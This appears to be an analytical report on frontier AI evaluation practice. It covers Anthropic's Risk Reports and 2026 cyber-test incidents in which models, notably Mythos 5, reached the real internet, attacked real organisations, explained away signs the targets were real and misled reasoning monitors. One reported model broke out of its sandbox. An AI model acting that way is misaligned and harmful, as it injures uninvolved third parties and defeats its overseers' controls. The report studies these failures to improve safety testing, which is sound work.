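The more important change for anyone comparing procedure with practice is that Anthropic now assesses the risks of its models together, whereas it previously decided which level of safeguards each model required. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some internal ones. Staff experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the same risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

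System cards still accompany each major release, but in this process they now mainly explain how the new model changes the latest Risk Report. They also describe the steps more briefly. In the June card, experts document their findings, Anthropic seeks "internal feedback", and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. The stress-testing team may be doing exactly what it did in February, but outsiders now have a less specific procedure to compare with the practice.

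Anthropic also added a step before it let staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely in February. It held a 24-hour internal review of the model's behaviour, its first such review, because it was worried that such a capable model might damage its internal systems.

In a contrasting change in July, Anthropic stated in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it may omit "high-effort" investigations, such as uplift trials, for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This is a reasonable way to save experts' time, but once a shortcut is part of the written procedure, comparing the procedure with practice will no longer reveal it.

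The allowance is also partly circular, because testers have to judge from the cheaper tests whether a model is weak enough to skip the expensive ones. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated chemical and biological tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic relied on additional evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 was still stronger in this field.

Developers have good reasons to revise rules that work badly. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts". The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a particular model is about to test them. Hollnagel advises investigating a gap between rule and practice before changing either, which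 partly supports both views.

### What other frameworks ask for

Other companies describe a similar sequence under different names. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, automated tests come first and deeper investigations can follow. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses early-warning evaluations, with alert thresholds set low enough that a model should trigger them before it reaches a critical level of ability.

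The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. For the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm, signatories promise state-of-the-art evaluations, serious elicitation, and adequate time and resources for the testers. They also promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent outside evaluators.

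The code comes closest to regulating the trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness, because it requires developers to give testers time. But all three texts leave most daily choices to the testers, including how many runs are enough and how many transcripts to read. Most shortcuts happen in these choices, for which there may be no written procedure.

### What records of the actual work leave out

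Notes by the people who did the work are the most direct evidence of what was done. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and listed several shortfalls. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late because the teams were improving their elicitation. Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic judged that all the shortfalls posed minimal risk. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work, and began to track gaps in elicitation systematically.

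The testers missed the deadline because they were being thorough, whereas the missing elicitation techniques could have made a model look less capable than it was. Checking dates would have revealed only the missed deadline. Somebody had to know what good elicitation looks like to notice that techniques were missing, and be willing to write that down.

Such notes can include only what the writers noticed and thought worth mentioning. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that late in the evaluation it discovered oversights that had put the company at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and overestimating how reliably staff could monitor its written reasoning. Anthropic adds that it is not confident it has found every such problem.

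Anthropic's policy requires the company either to maintain safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them or to report noteworthy deviations. The August 2026 report disclosed a large deviation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were missing for eleven months. This duty covers only safeguards, so if a tester cuts the number of runs in an evaluation from ten to five, the public may never hear of it.

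Changelogs, the dated lists of corrections at the front of some system cards, record smaller mistakes. Anthropic published the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Two days later, it corrected the label on figures in three sections from "Mythos" to "Fable". It also corrected the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on the Vending-Bench test from "max effort" to "high effort" (effort controls how much a model reasons before it answers). These are ordinary errors to make when finishing a document of more than 300 pages, and they were visible enough for somebody to catch quickly.

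One of the corrections of 25 June concerned BenchCAD, another of the capability tests. Anthropic had described a change to the grading that the runs behind its published scores had not yet used. For 16 days, then, a small part of the system card described work-as-imagined, though readers would have taken it for work-as-done. They could not have discovered this from the scores alone.

The other correction changed "low" to "very low" in the executive summary's description of the risk from misaligned behaviour, to match the detailed section. The scale has few steps, so a one-word error can matter. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Someone who had read only the uncorrected June summary would have seen no change.

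Changelogs occasionally record a shortcut as well as an error. In March 2026, Anthropic used an improved detector to recheck Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The detector flagged three more questions that the model, working alone, had solved in unintended ways. Staff marked the three answers wrong instead of rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. In a version of the test where several agents worked together, the detector flagged 11 questions. Staff blocked the leaked answers and reran these questions, and eight of the 11 answers were still correct. That score fell by the same amount, from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

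If the staff had marked all 11 answers wrong, the second score would have fallen by about 0.88 points. Marking answers wrong therefore probably made the model look slightly weaker than it was. That hardly matters in a test of web searching, where a developer might want to be cautious about overstating its product's ability. But in a test meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the same shortcut would make the result falsely reassuring.

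A changelog does not show how a mistake arose, who noticed it, or which mistakes remain unnoticed. It records corrections to a document, so a badly run test that was described accurately would need no entry. A long changelog may mean careless work or careful checking afterwards, and the absence of one is not evidence of accuracy.

Incident reports usually explain causes in more detail, but someone has to discover the incident first. In the 2026 cases where tests reached real computer systems, Anthropic did not notice the unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old runs. Incident reports also leave out the days when the same shortcut did no harm, a weakness Dekker identified in accident studies.

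Outside reviewers have less reason to protect the developer, though they often see only what it gives them. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers objected to the report's argument, which they thought missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. They had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence. Their criticism of the report's conclusion is valuable, but it reveals little about how staff ran the tests. The review also lagged behind model releases. METR examined the report as it stood on 27 April, by which time Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the report did not cover.

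Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model above a high threshold for automating AI research and also leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, but thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report. Roughly once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. This check is designed to examine "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that the stress-testing team commented on a report without assessing the quality of the comments.

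### What interviews and observation could add

Documents rarely record the small decisions that Grant and Guthrie saw in general practices, such as a secretary delaying a dose because she knew the patient. In an evaluation, this might be a tester restarting a crashed run without recording it, or reading only twenty transcripts because they all look alike. Interviews can bring out some of these decisions, since people will often explain habits they would leave out of a report. Developers already ask their own staff what a model can do, as Anthropic did in a survey for Opus 4.6, but that is different from asking how somebody tested it.

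Interviews also have a weakness, because people describe the work as they imagine it. If Hounsgaard had only asked the six physicians at the Danish spine centre how their colleagues sorted referrals, they would have given confident but mistaken answers. Someone had to look at the forms to find out how the referrals were actually sorted.

Grant and Guthrie's combination of interviews and long observation is a good model for studying evaluators. A researcher could follow one evaluation from the first task to the release decision, compare their notes with the system card, and ask the testers about each difference. Such research should include evaluations in which nothing went wrong. The developer would have to admit an outsider to confidential work during its busiest weeks, and testers might be more careful while being watched. Grant and Guthrie observed some practices long enough to give people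 time to return to their normal habits, but a study of a single model release might last only a few weeks.

### Why the published record cannot give a success rate

Organisations are more likely to document failures than successes, and open organisations are more likely than secretive ones to publish those documents. Suppose two developers each take the same shortcut 100 times, and it fails five times for each of them. The first publishes all five failures and the second publishes none. An outsider would see five failures and no successes, and might conclude that the shortcut is reckless and that the first developer is more careless than the second, even though the shortcut worked 95 times out of 100 for both.

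In commentary on the August Risk Report, thezvi found some of the disclosures alarming but was moderately reassured overall, having expected mistakes at least as bad and not having expected Anthropic to reveal them. Thezvi acknowledges that this reassurance depends on the company not having left out the worst mistakes.

Failures that nobody detects are also missing from the record, so published cases may make shortcuts look either more or less dangerous than they are. Collecting more cases of the same kind would not show which. Estimating how often a shortcut works requires counting every time people used it, including the uneventful times.

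Anthropic came close to such a count for one hazard when it searched its old runs. According to thezvi, it found 141,006 runs with unintended internet access, three of which involved breaking into real websites. That is about one in 47,000, so a tester who had watched several thousand of these runs would very probably have seen no break-in. The rate applies only to those models and tasks, and a more capable model given the same access might do damage far more often.

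## Setting up the test environment

The old runs that Anthropic searched in July 2026 were cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to attack a computer system that testers have built for the purpose. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, have both described such tests in which models acted against real people or organisations. Nobody at Anthropic or its testing partner knew that their test machines could reach the internet, whereas AISI's testers had connected theirs on purpose.

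Many of these tests are capture-the-flag challenges. Testers hide secret information, the "flag", on a machine in a simulated network, often called a cyber range, and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. The model works as an agent, acting by itself over many steps. Before it starts, the testers have to decide what it can reach, which safeguards to leave on, what to tell it about its limits, and who will check that everything works as described.

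### What testers have to decide

The riskiest decision is whether to connect the sandbox to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its agents needed internet access to download tools, and the test was meant to match what a capable human attacker could do. Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests for leading AI developers, similarly argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that attack scenarios are less realistic without the internet because real attackers rely on it. If testers run the model offline, they may underestimate its abilities, and the developer may then release it with too few safeguards.

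This is a good argument for giving a model whatever an attacker would use, but a weaker one for letting it contact anyone at all. Testers can copy the necessary tools into the sandbox in advance or allow connections only to a short list of addresses. Both options take work and lose some realism, so open access is a shortcut as well as a design choice.

Testers also decide whether to leave the developer's safeguards on. Developers usually release models with classifiers, automatic filters that detect and block prohibited activity such as writing malicious software. Testers often switch these off to find out what the model could do if somebody got past them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says this is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Switching off the classifiers does not remove a model's safety training,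 which the models in Anthropic's incidents still had.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends writing limits in the prompt as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). The difference matters most when the environment is set up incorrectly. If a model has been told it has no internet access and finds a working connection, it has evidence that the claim is false or that the connection is part of the simulation. The model would break no instruction by using it, but would if it had been told not to access the internet.

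Even a clear instruction may have less effect as a long run goes on. Anthropic (2026) replayed one of its own incidents, involving Mythos 5, from points close to the model's harmful actions. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, and in 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier. With no reminder, it never stopped. The original run had more than 1,800 steps, so a limit stated once at the start might have had little effect by the end. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the model was already pursuing a harmful plan when it read the reminder, and a model that read the same words at the start might never have formed the plan. An Australian government guide from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, still advises against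 relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

A task also needs a solution that the model can reach without breaking the rules. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The task became impossible during the run, so a check beforehand would not have revealed the problem. The model searched for its missing target and ended up on the internet. Anthropic later replayed this run with an added instruction that let the model end the task, without penalty, if it believed that the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four steps of finding the target gone. This precaution is easy to add, but a model with this option might also abandon tasks that are merely difficult, which would make it look less capable than it is.

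In another experiment, Anthropic built a simulated task whose only solution lay outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. At least with these models, then, stating the limits does not remove the need to make the task solvable within them.

Finally, somebody has to verify the set-up, which is harder than it sounds. In the incident with the missing target, the model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack. A tester who checked only the model's own machine could have found no connection and concluded that the sandbox was sealed. Verification is even harder when one organisation writes the prompt and another builds the network, as happened with Anthropic and Irregular.

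### Anthropic and Irregular

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic identified three incidents within a day and published an account on 30 July. In each, a Claude model working on a capture-the-flag challenge reached the internet and broke into the real systems of an outside organisation.

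The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, because four involved attacks on the same organisation. Counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate, to about one in 23,500. Either way, the rate is hard to interpret without knowing which models and tests the total includes. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic for this information and complained in September that it had not fully answered.

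Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic says the connection was open because of a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and that neither company knew about it until the July search. The prompts therefore described work-as-imagined. The model was the first to encounter the difference between the prompt and the actual environment, but it had no instruction to report it, and nobody was watching closely enough to notice.

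Neither company has explained exactly who misunderstood what. Irregular now plans to work with its customers on a clearer way to document the set-up and assumptions of each challenge, which suggests that they previously lacked a reliable shared record. Without one, each side can easily assume that the other has checked the connection, as the Danish family doctor and the spine centre did with the scan report. Casar also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. The answers would show whether both companies had relied on a check that neither was responsible for making.

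Irregular also typically has only 48 to 72 hours before a release to run at least thousands of simulations across several models. If that timetable applied to Anthropic's longest incident, a single 34-hour run would have taken about half to 70 per cent of the available time. A tester who waited for it to finish would have had little time left to read what had happened.

Irregular's usual check on company names also failed. When its engineers invent a company for a scenario, they check that no real company or website has the same name, but for the scenario behind the four runs they missed a little-known website. Some models had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and took it for the target. A name check can also go out of date, since anyone may register the name a month later. Irregular now wants to repeat the check before each run.

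Several developers used Irregular's environments, so the mistake affected more than one of them. The Record reports that OpenAI also acknowledged an incident in which one of its models reached the internet from an Irregular test and compromised a website that had the same name as its target. Sharing a test environment saves each developer the work of building one, but it can also expose them all to the same fault. If each developer trusts the environment because the others use it, nobody may look for that fault.

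The companies' accounts differ on how far the problem extended. Irregular traces it to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three July incidents. Open connections in several scenarios would suggest an inadequate checking process rather than an isolated slip.

On 31 August, Anthropic admitted that its protection had depended mainly on one safeguard, a correctly configured test environment. When that configuration was wrong, little else kept the model from reaching the outside world. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the classifiers, and the prompts did not say which systems were off limits. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

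From April, Anthropic ran a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It acknowledges that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. A likely reason is that, as Anthropic observes in its July account, a range containing only fictional targets can seem low-risk because nothing inside it is real. Staff may have concentrated on the places where they expected danger, and not expected an attack to start from a simulated company.

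### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic called what had happened "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. (Alignment means that a model reliably acts as people intend, including by respecting limits.) On this account, the models attacked real systems because the prompts had led them to think everything they could reach was simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models stopped when it realised its target was real.

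By the end of August, Anthropic's preliminary investigation had identified two alignment problems in addition to the operational one. On 9 September, it reported a fuller assessment and a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. Anthropic now concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

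The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the information it had received during the incident, one item at a time, and asked whether each item came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79 per cent of the items as real. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised a sign that a system was real in only about 1 per cent of its steps. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because only the copies were asked directly. But the original described what it saw as part of the simulation in 72 per cent of its steps, so it had not simply overlooked the issue.

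The researchers also replayed parts of the run with more signs that the internet was real. These signs made Mythos 5 more likely to mention that possibility, but did not significantly change what it did. It abandoned its original plan only when they inserted an unambiguous statement that it was dealing with a live system on the public internet. Even then, it sometimes looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

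The encouraging case from July also looked weaker when researchers replayed the newest model's run from shortly before it had stopped. The model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of replays. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but its good behaviour in the original run seems to have been partly luck.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulations of AISI's incident. Mythos 5 often claimed, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems, though less prominently. These results support Anthropic's revised view, because AISI's test used a different environment and did not depend on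 a false claim about internet access.

Anthropic's first explanation is an example of Hollnagel's stop rule. The company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it stopped at a plausible cause and relied on what the models had written about their own beliefs. It later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Publishing early was still reasonable, because other developers could start checking their own tests while Anthropic continued its investigation. However, investigators may become attached to an early explanation, especially when it suits them. A developer can repair a test environment in weeks, whereas a flaw in the model affects the product it sells. Anthropic deserves some credit for revising its explanation in the less convenient direction.

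The two explanations are compatible, because the open connection made the harm possible and the models' conduct then caused it. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But the revised explanation is more worrying for testers. Correcting the prompt might have been enough if the models had merely believed a false statement, but if they tend to explain away evidence that gets in the way of a task, testers need barriers that work whatever the model believes.

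### The UK AI Security Institute

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total. In 10 of these runs, agents acted outside the scope of the test against real people and organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models stayed within scope in all 44 of their runs.

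The rate for Mythos 5 was therefore about one run in five, compared with one in 23,500 among the runs that Anthropic reviewed in July. The figures are not directly comparable, because AISI's come from a few days of testing on one difficult exercise, with internet access deliberately allowed. Still, they show that the rate for a particular combination of model, task and environment can be far higher than a low average suggests. A tester who had used Anthropic's average to estimate the risk of AISI's exercise would have expected no incidents.

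AISI had chosen the most permissive settings, allowing access to the open internet and, as a trusted partner of the developers, switching off their cybersecurity classifiers. Both choices were standard in its cyber testing and, according to AISI, common in the field. AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet against outsiders, because it had previously been unclear whether models with safety training needed such an instruction.

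In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task seem impossible to the agent unless it went beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks that tasks which seem nearly impossible push models towards more transgressive solutions. But this cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI also had not built any monitoring for the evaluation as it ran. The out-of-scope behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of that alert. AISI found no real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on the vigilance of people outside the test.

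According to the report, AISI had judged the risk of allowing internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges, where agents had the most practice at attacking things. Realism probably mattered most in the cyber ranges, so the argument for an exception was strongest in the tests where a failure could do the most damage.

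AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months. By 1 October, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designed evaluations, and was able to resume most of its work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that deliberate internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing. Because AISI had put off being thorough, it could not use its riskiest tests to examine new models during the pause.

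### An unnoticed gap and an outdated habit

Anthropic and Irregular believed the test environment was sealed, but it wasn't. This was a gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done. Somebody could have found the problem before the first run by comparing the prompt with the network.

The same comparison between plan and practice would have revealed little wrong with AISI's decision on internet access, because AISI intended its agents to have open access and the staff knew they had it. The misconfigured prompts, by contrast, were an ordinary departure from the plan. The ability of the models using the connection had changed since AISI first accepted the risk, so AISI needed to compare its present conditions with those at the time of that decision.

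*Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* (Woods and Branlat, 2011) identifies three ways in which organisations that are good at adapting can still break down. One is getting stuck in outdated behaviours, when people keep relying on what worked before although conditions have changed. AISI's case fits this closely. Years of testing had given it no obvious reason to distrust open internet access, and that experience was an accurate guide to weaker models. The practice became standard because it had worked, and people rarely ask whether the original reasons for a standard practice still hold.

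Woods and Branlat describe another pattern, decompensation, in which problems grow faster than people can respond to them. Until that happens, extra effort may hide the strain. Anthropic came close to this in spring 2026 with its training environments, which resemble test environments and can contain the same faults. According to Anthropic, staff were producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and faults were accumulating faster than reviewers could deal with them. In April, it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and opportunities to cheat.

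That freeze is a good example of restoring thoroughness before an accident forces it, but it did not remove every fault. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. It suspects that the remaining faults may have contributed to the July incidents by teaching models to pursue success by any means. To test this, it trained a model on 80 faulty environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that faulty environments can produce such behaviour, but does not establish that they contributed to the July incidents.

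The remaining pattern is working at cross-purposes, in which people each adapt sensibly to their own goals but together undermine a shared one. This partly describes Anthropic and Irregular. Irregular made its simulated companies realistic so that the test would resemble a real attack, and Anthropic removed the classifiers to measure the model's full ability. Both choices were reasonable if the environment was sealed, but it wasn't. The realism made real targets harder to distinguish from simulated ones, and the classifiers that would have blocked the attacks were off. However, the companies' goals did not conflict, and a simple failure to check explains more of what happened.

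### Applying the four questions

The failures were difficult to see in both cases. Anthropic's earliest known incident happened in January and came to light in August. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either. The test scores might not have helped, because a model that goes onto the internet and never finds the flag looks like one that failed the task. Irregular adds that the incidents usually began hundreds of steps into a run, in logs full of attacks that the test was supposed to produce. AISI detected its incident in three days, but it relied on a general alarm that picked up one unusual kind of traffic. AISI has since been auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

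Anthropic had very little independent protection because several parts of its set-up relied on the belief that the environment was sealed, so one mistake about the network undermined them all. Staff thought it was safe to switch off the classifiers, and they wrote the prompt on the same assumption, which encouraged the models to treat real systems as simulated. Adding more checks does not necessarily solve this problem. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation misled them. A monitor that compared network traffic with a list of permitted addresses would not have depended on the model's explanation.

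AISI relied on the models' safety training to keep them from attacking outsiders, although nobody had established how well that training would hold up in a long, difficult cyberattack exercise. Afterwards, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

Conditions had changed for everyone since Anthropic began its cyber evaluations in February 2025 with 40 capture-the-flag challenges and a far less capable model. Later results from AISI show that a judgement about risk can quickly go out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July test, never solved a harder cyber range called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the two newer OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. An annual review of internet access would have been too slow to catch a change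 of this size, so testers would do better to reconsider access with every new model.

AISI does best on the question of whether people knew about the shortcut. Its staff had chosen the open connection, so they could at least have reconsidered it, whereas nobody at Anthropic or Irregular could allow for a connection they did not know existed. But that question covers only people who rely on the result of a test. The people and companies that the agents targeted had no stake in the result and had not agreed to take part. When setting up a test environment, testers also need to ask who would be harmed if the shortcut failed, and whether those people had any say.

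On these answers, Anthropic's unverified connection was a latent hazard from the start, while AISI's open access was a defensible adaptation that became a hazard as the models improved. Switching off safeguards remains easier to justify after both incidents, because it is hard to measure a model's full ability with the filters on, and a properly sealed sandbox keeps the added risk away from outsiders. AISI has drawn much the same distinction in practice. It now requires a positive reason to grant internet access, but it still switched off the cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy tests.

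## Deciding how hard to push the model and how often to run the test

Elicitation means finding out the most a model can do. Testers switch off the model's safeguards, choose a scaffold and a prompt, and decide how long the model may work, how many attempts it gets and how many snapshots of it to test. Doing each step thoroughly takes more money or time, and most shortcuts make the model look weaker than it is.

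### Why failure proves less than success

A model that breaks into a test machine once can clearly do it. If it fails, the testers know only that it did not succeed with those tools, those instructions and that much time. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, write that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. In their main example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws in a cybersecurity test. When another team gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

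Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed test is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. The strength of the evidence depends on how hard the testers tried and which threat they are worried about. Barnett and Thiergart accept that when the danger is human misuse, testers only have to be better than the attackers at getting results out of the model. If a skilled team with good tools fails repeatedly, a lone criminal with worse tools will probably fail too. The same result is much weaker evidence about what a government with a larger budget could do, or criminals who get a better scaffold a year later. It is also weaker evidence about a model pursuing its own aims, which might use abilities that no tester drew out.

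### Scaffold and prompt

One of the tests for Claude Opus 4.6 asked the model to speed up a kernel, a piece of low-level code whose efficiency matters for AI training. The model made the code up to 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software around the model, and up to 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about eight hours to reach 200 times and about 40 hours to reach 300. The official threshold was only 100 times, which the model passed with both scaffolds, but Anthropic took the gap between the two results as a sign that its tools were limiting the model's performance.

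The choice of scaffold can also change how two models compare. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 65.4 per cent. Anthropic measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex at 57.5 per cent in the scaffold it had used for Opus, and at 64.7 per cent in OpenAI's own. Switching to OpenAI's scaffold cut Opus's lead from 7.9 points to 0.7. Anthropic used the higher OpenAI figure in its summary table, although the lower one would have made Opus look better.

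Epoch AI, a research group that runs many such tests, found that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking. It recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and the leading commercial products to find out what the best models can do. Customising the scaffold for each model takes more work, and testers may end up tuning it to the test.

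A simple scaffold does not always perform much worse than a specialised one. METR (2026) compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the specialised coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that neither product did better with the two models it tried, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an online critique, argues that METR's scaffold is almost certainly worse than these products and that METR never tests models inside them. A reply from METR's side pointed out that it had. The critic was judging METR's work-as-imagined. METR's spot check is a modest precaution that makes relying on its own simpler scaffolds much easier to defend, but it covers only those models and tasks, so METR will have to repeat it for new ones.

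Prompts seem to matter less, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI tried different prompts and randomness settings on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and got scores from 74 to 80 per cent, a range that chance could explain. Epoch AI expects larger effects in tests where the model works as an agent. However, when Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to use its tools as much as possible and write its own tests first, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 80.8 to 81.4 per cent.

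### How long the model may work

Opus 4.6 scored 55.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench at low reasoning effort, 61.1 at medium and 65.4 at the maximum. Low effort used 40 per cent fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so a tester could save a good deal of money by choosing it, but the score would be about ten points lower than at maximum effort.

A model can score lower at its maximum effort setting than at a lower one. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7 per cent at high effort and 59.5 per cent at the maximum. In its AI research tests, Anthropic also found cases where the model kept working on a solution that was already correct and introduced errors late in the run. Testers who always use the maximum setting can therefore underestimate a model while believing they have been thorough.

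Testers also have to set a token budget, the point at which they stop a run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with Irregular, reports that since November 2025 the best models have been able to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5 per cent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold.

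Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, each doubling adds about five points, so going from 50 million to 100 million tokens per run would add about five points, and going to 200 million would add about five more. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. One run is affordable, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each.

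A fixed token budget also cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a skilled person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model completed AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

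The token budget greatly affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a given probability. For the best models on AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the horizon at 80 per cent reliability was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The newest models gained the most from a larger budget, so testers who kept the same limit from year to year would underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

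Bigger budgets are not worth paying for everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much models gained when they could spend more than the usual maximum:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
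| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The two larger gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. Still, the table shows that the size of the usual budget is a poor guide to whether a larger one would help. HealthBench had the smallest budget, and results on it barely improved with a much larger one.

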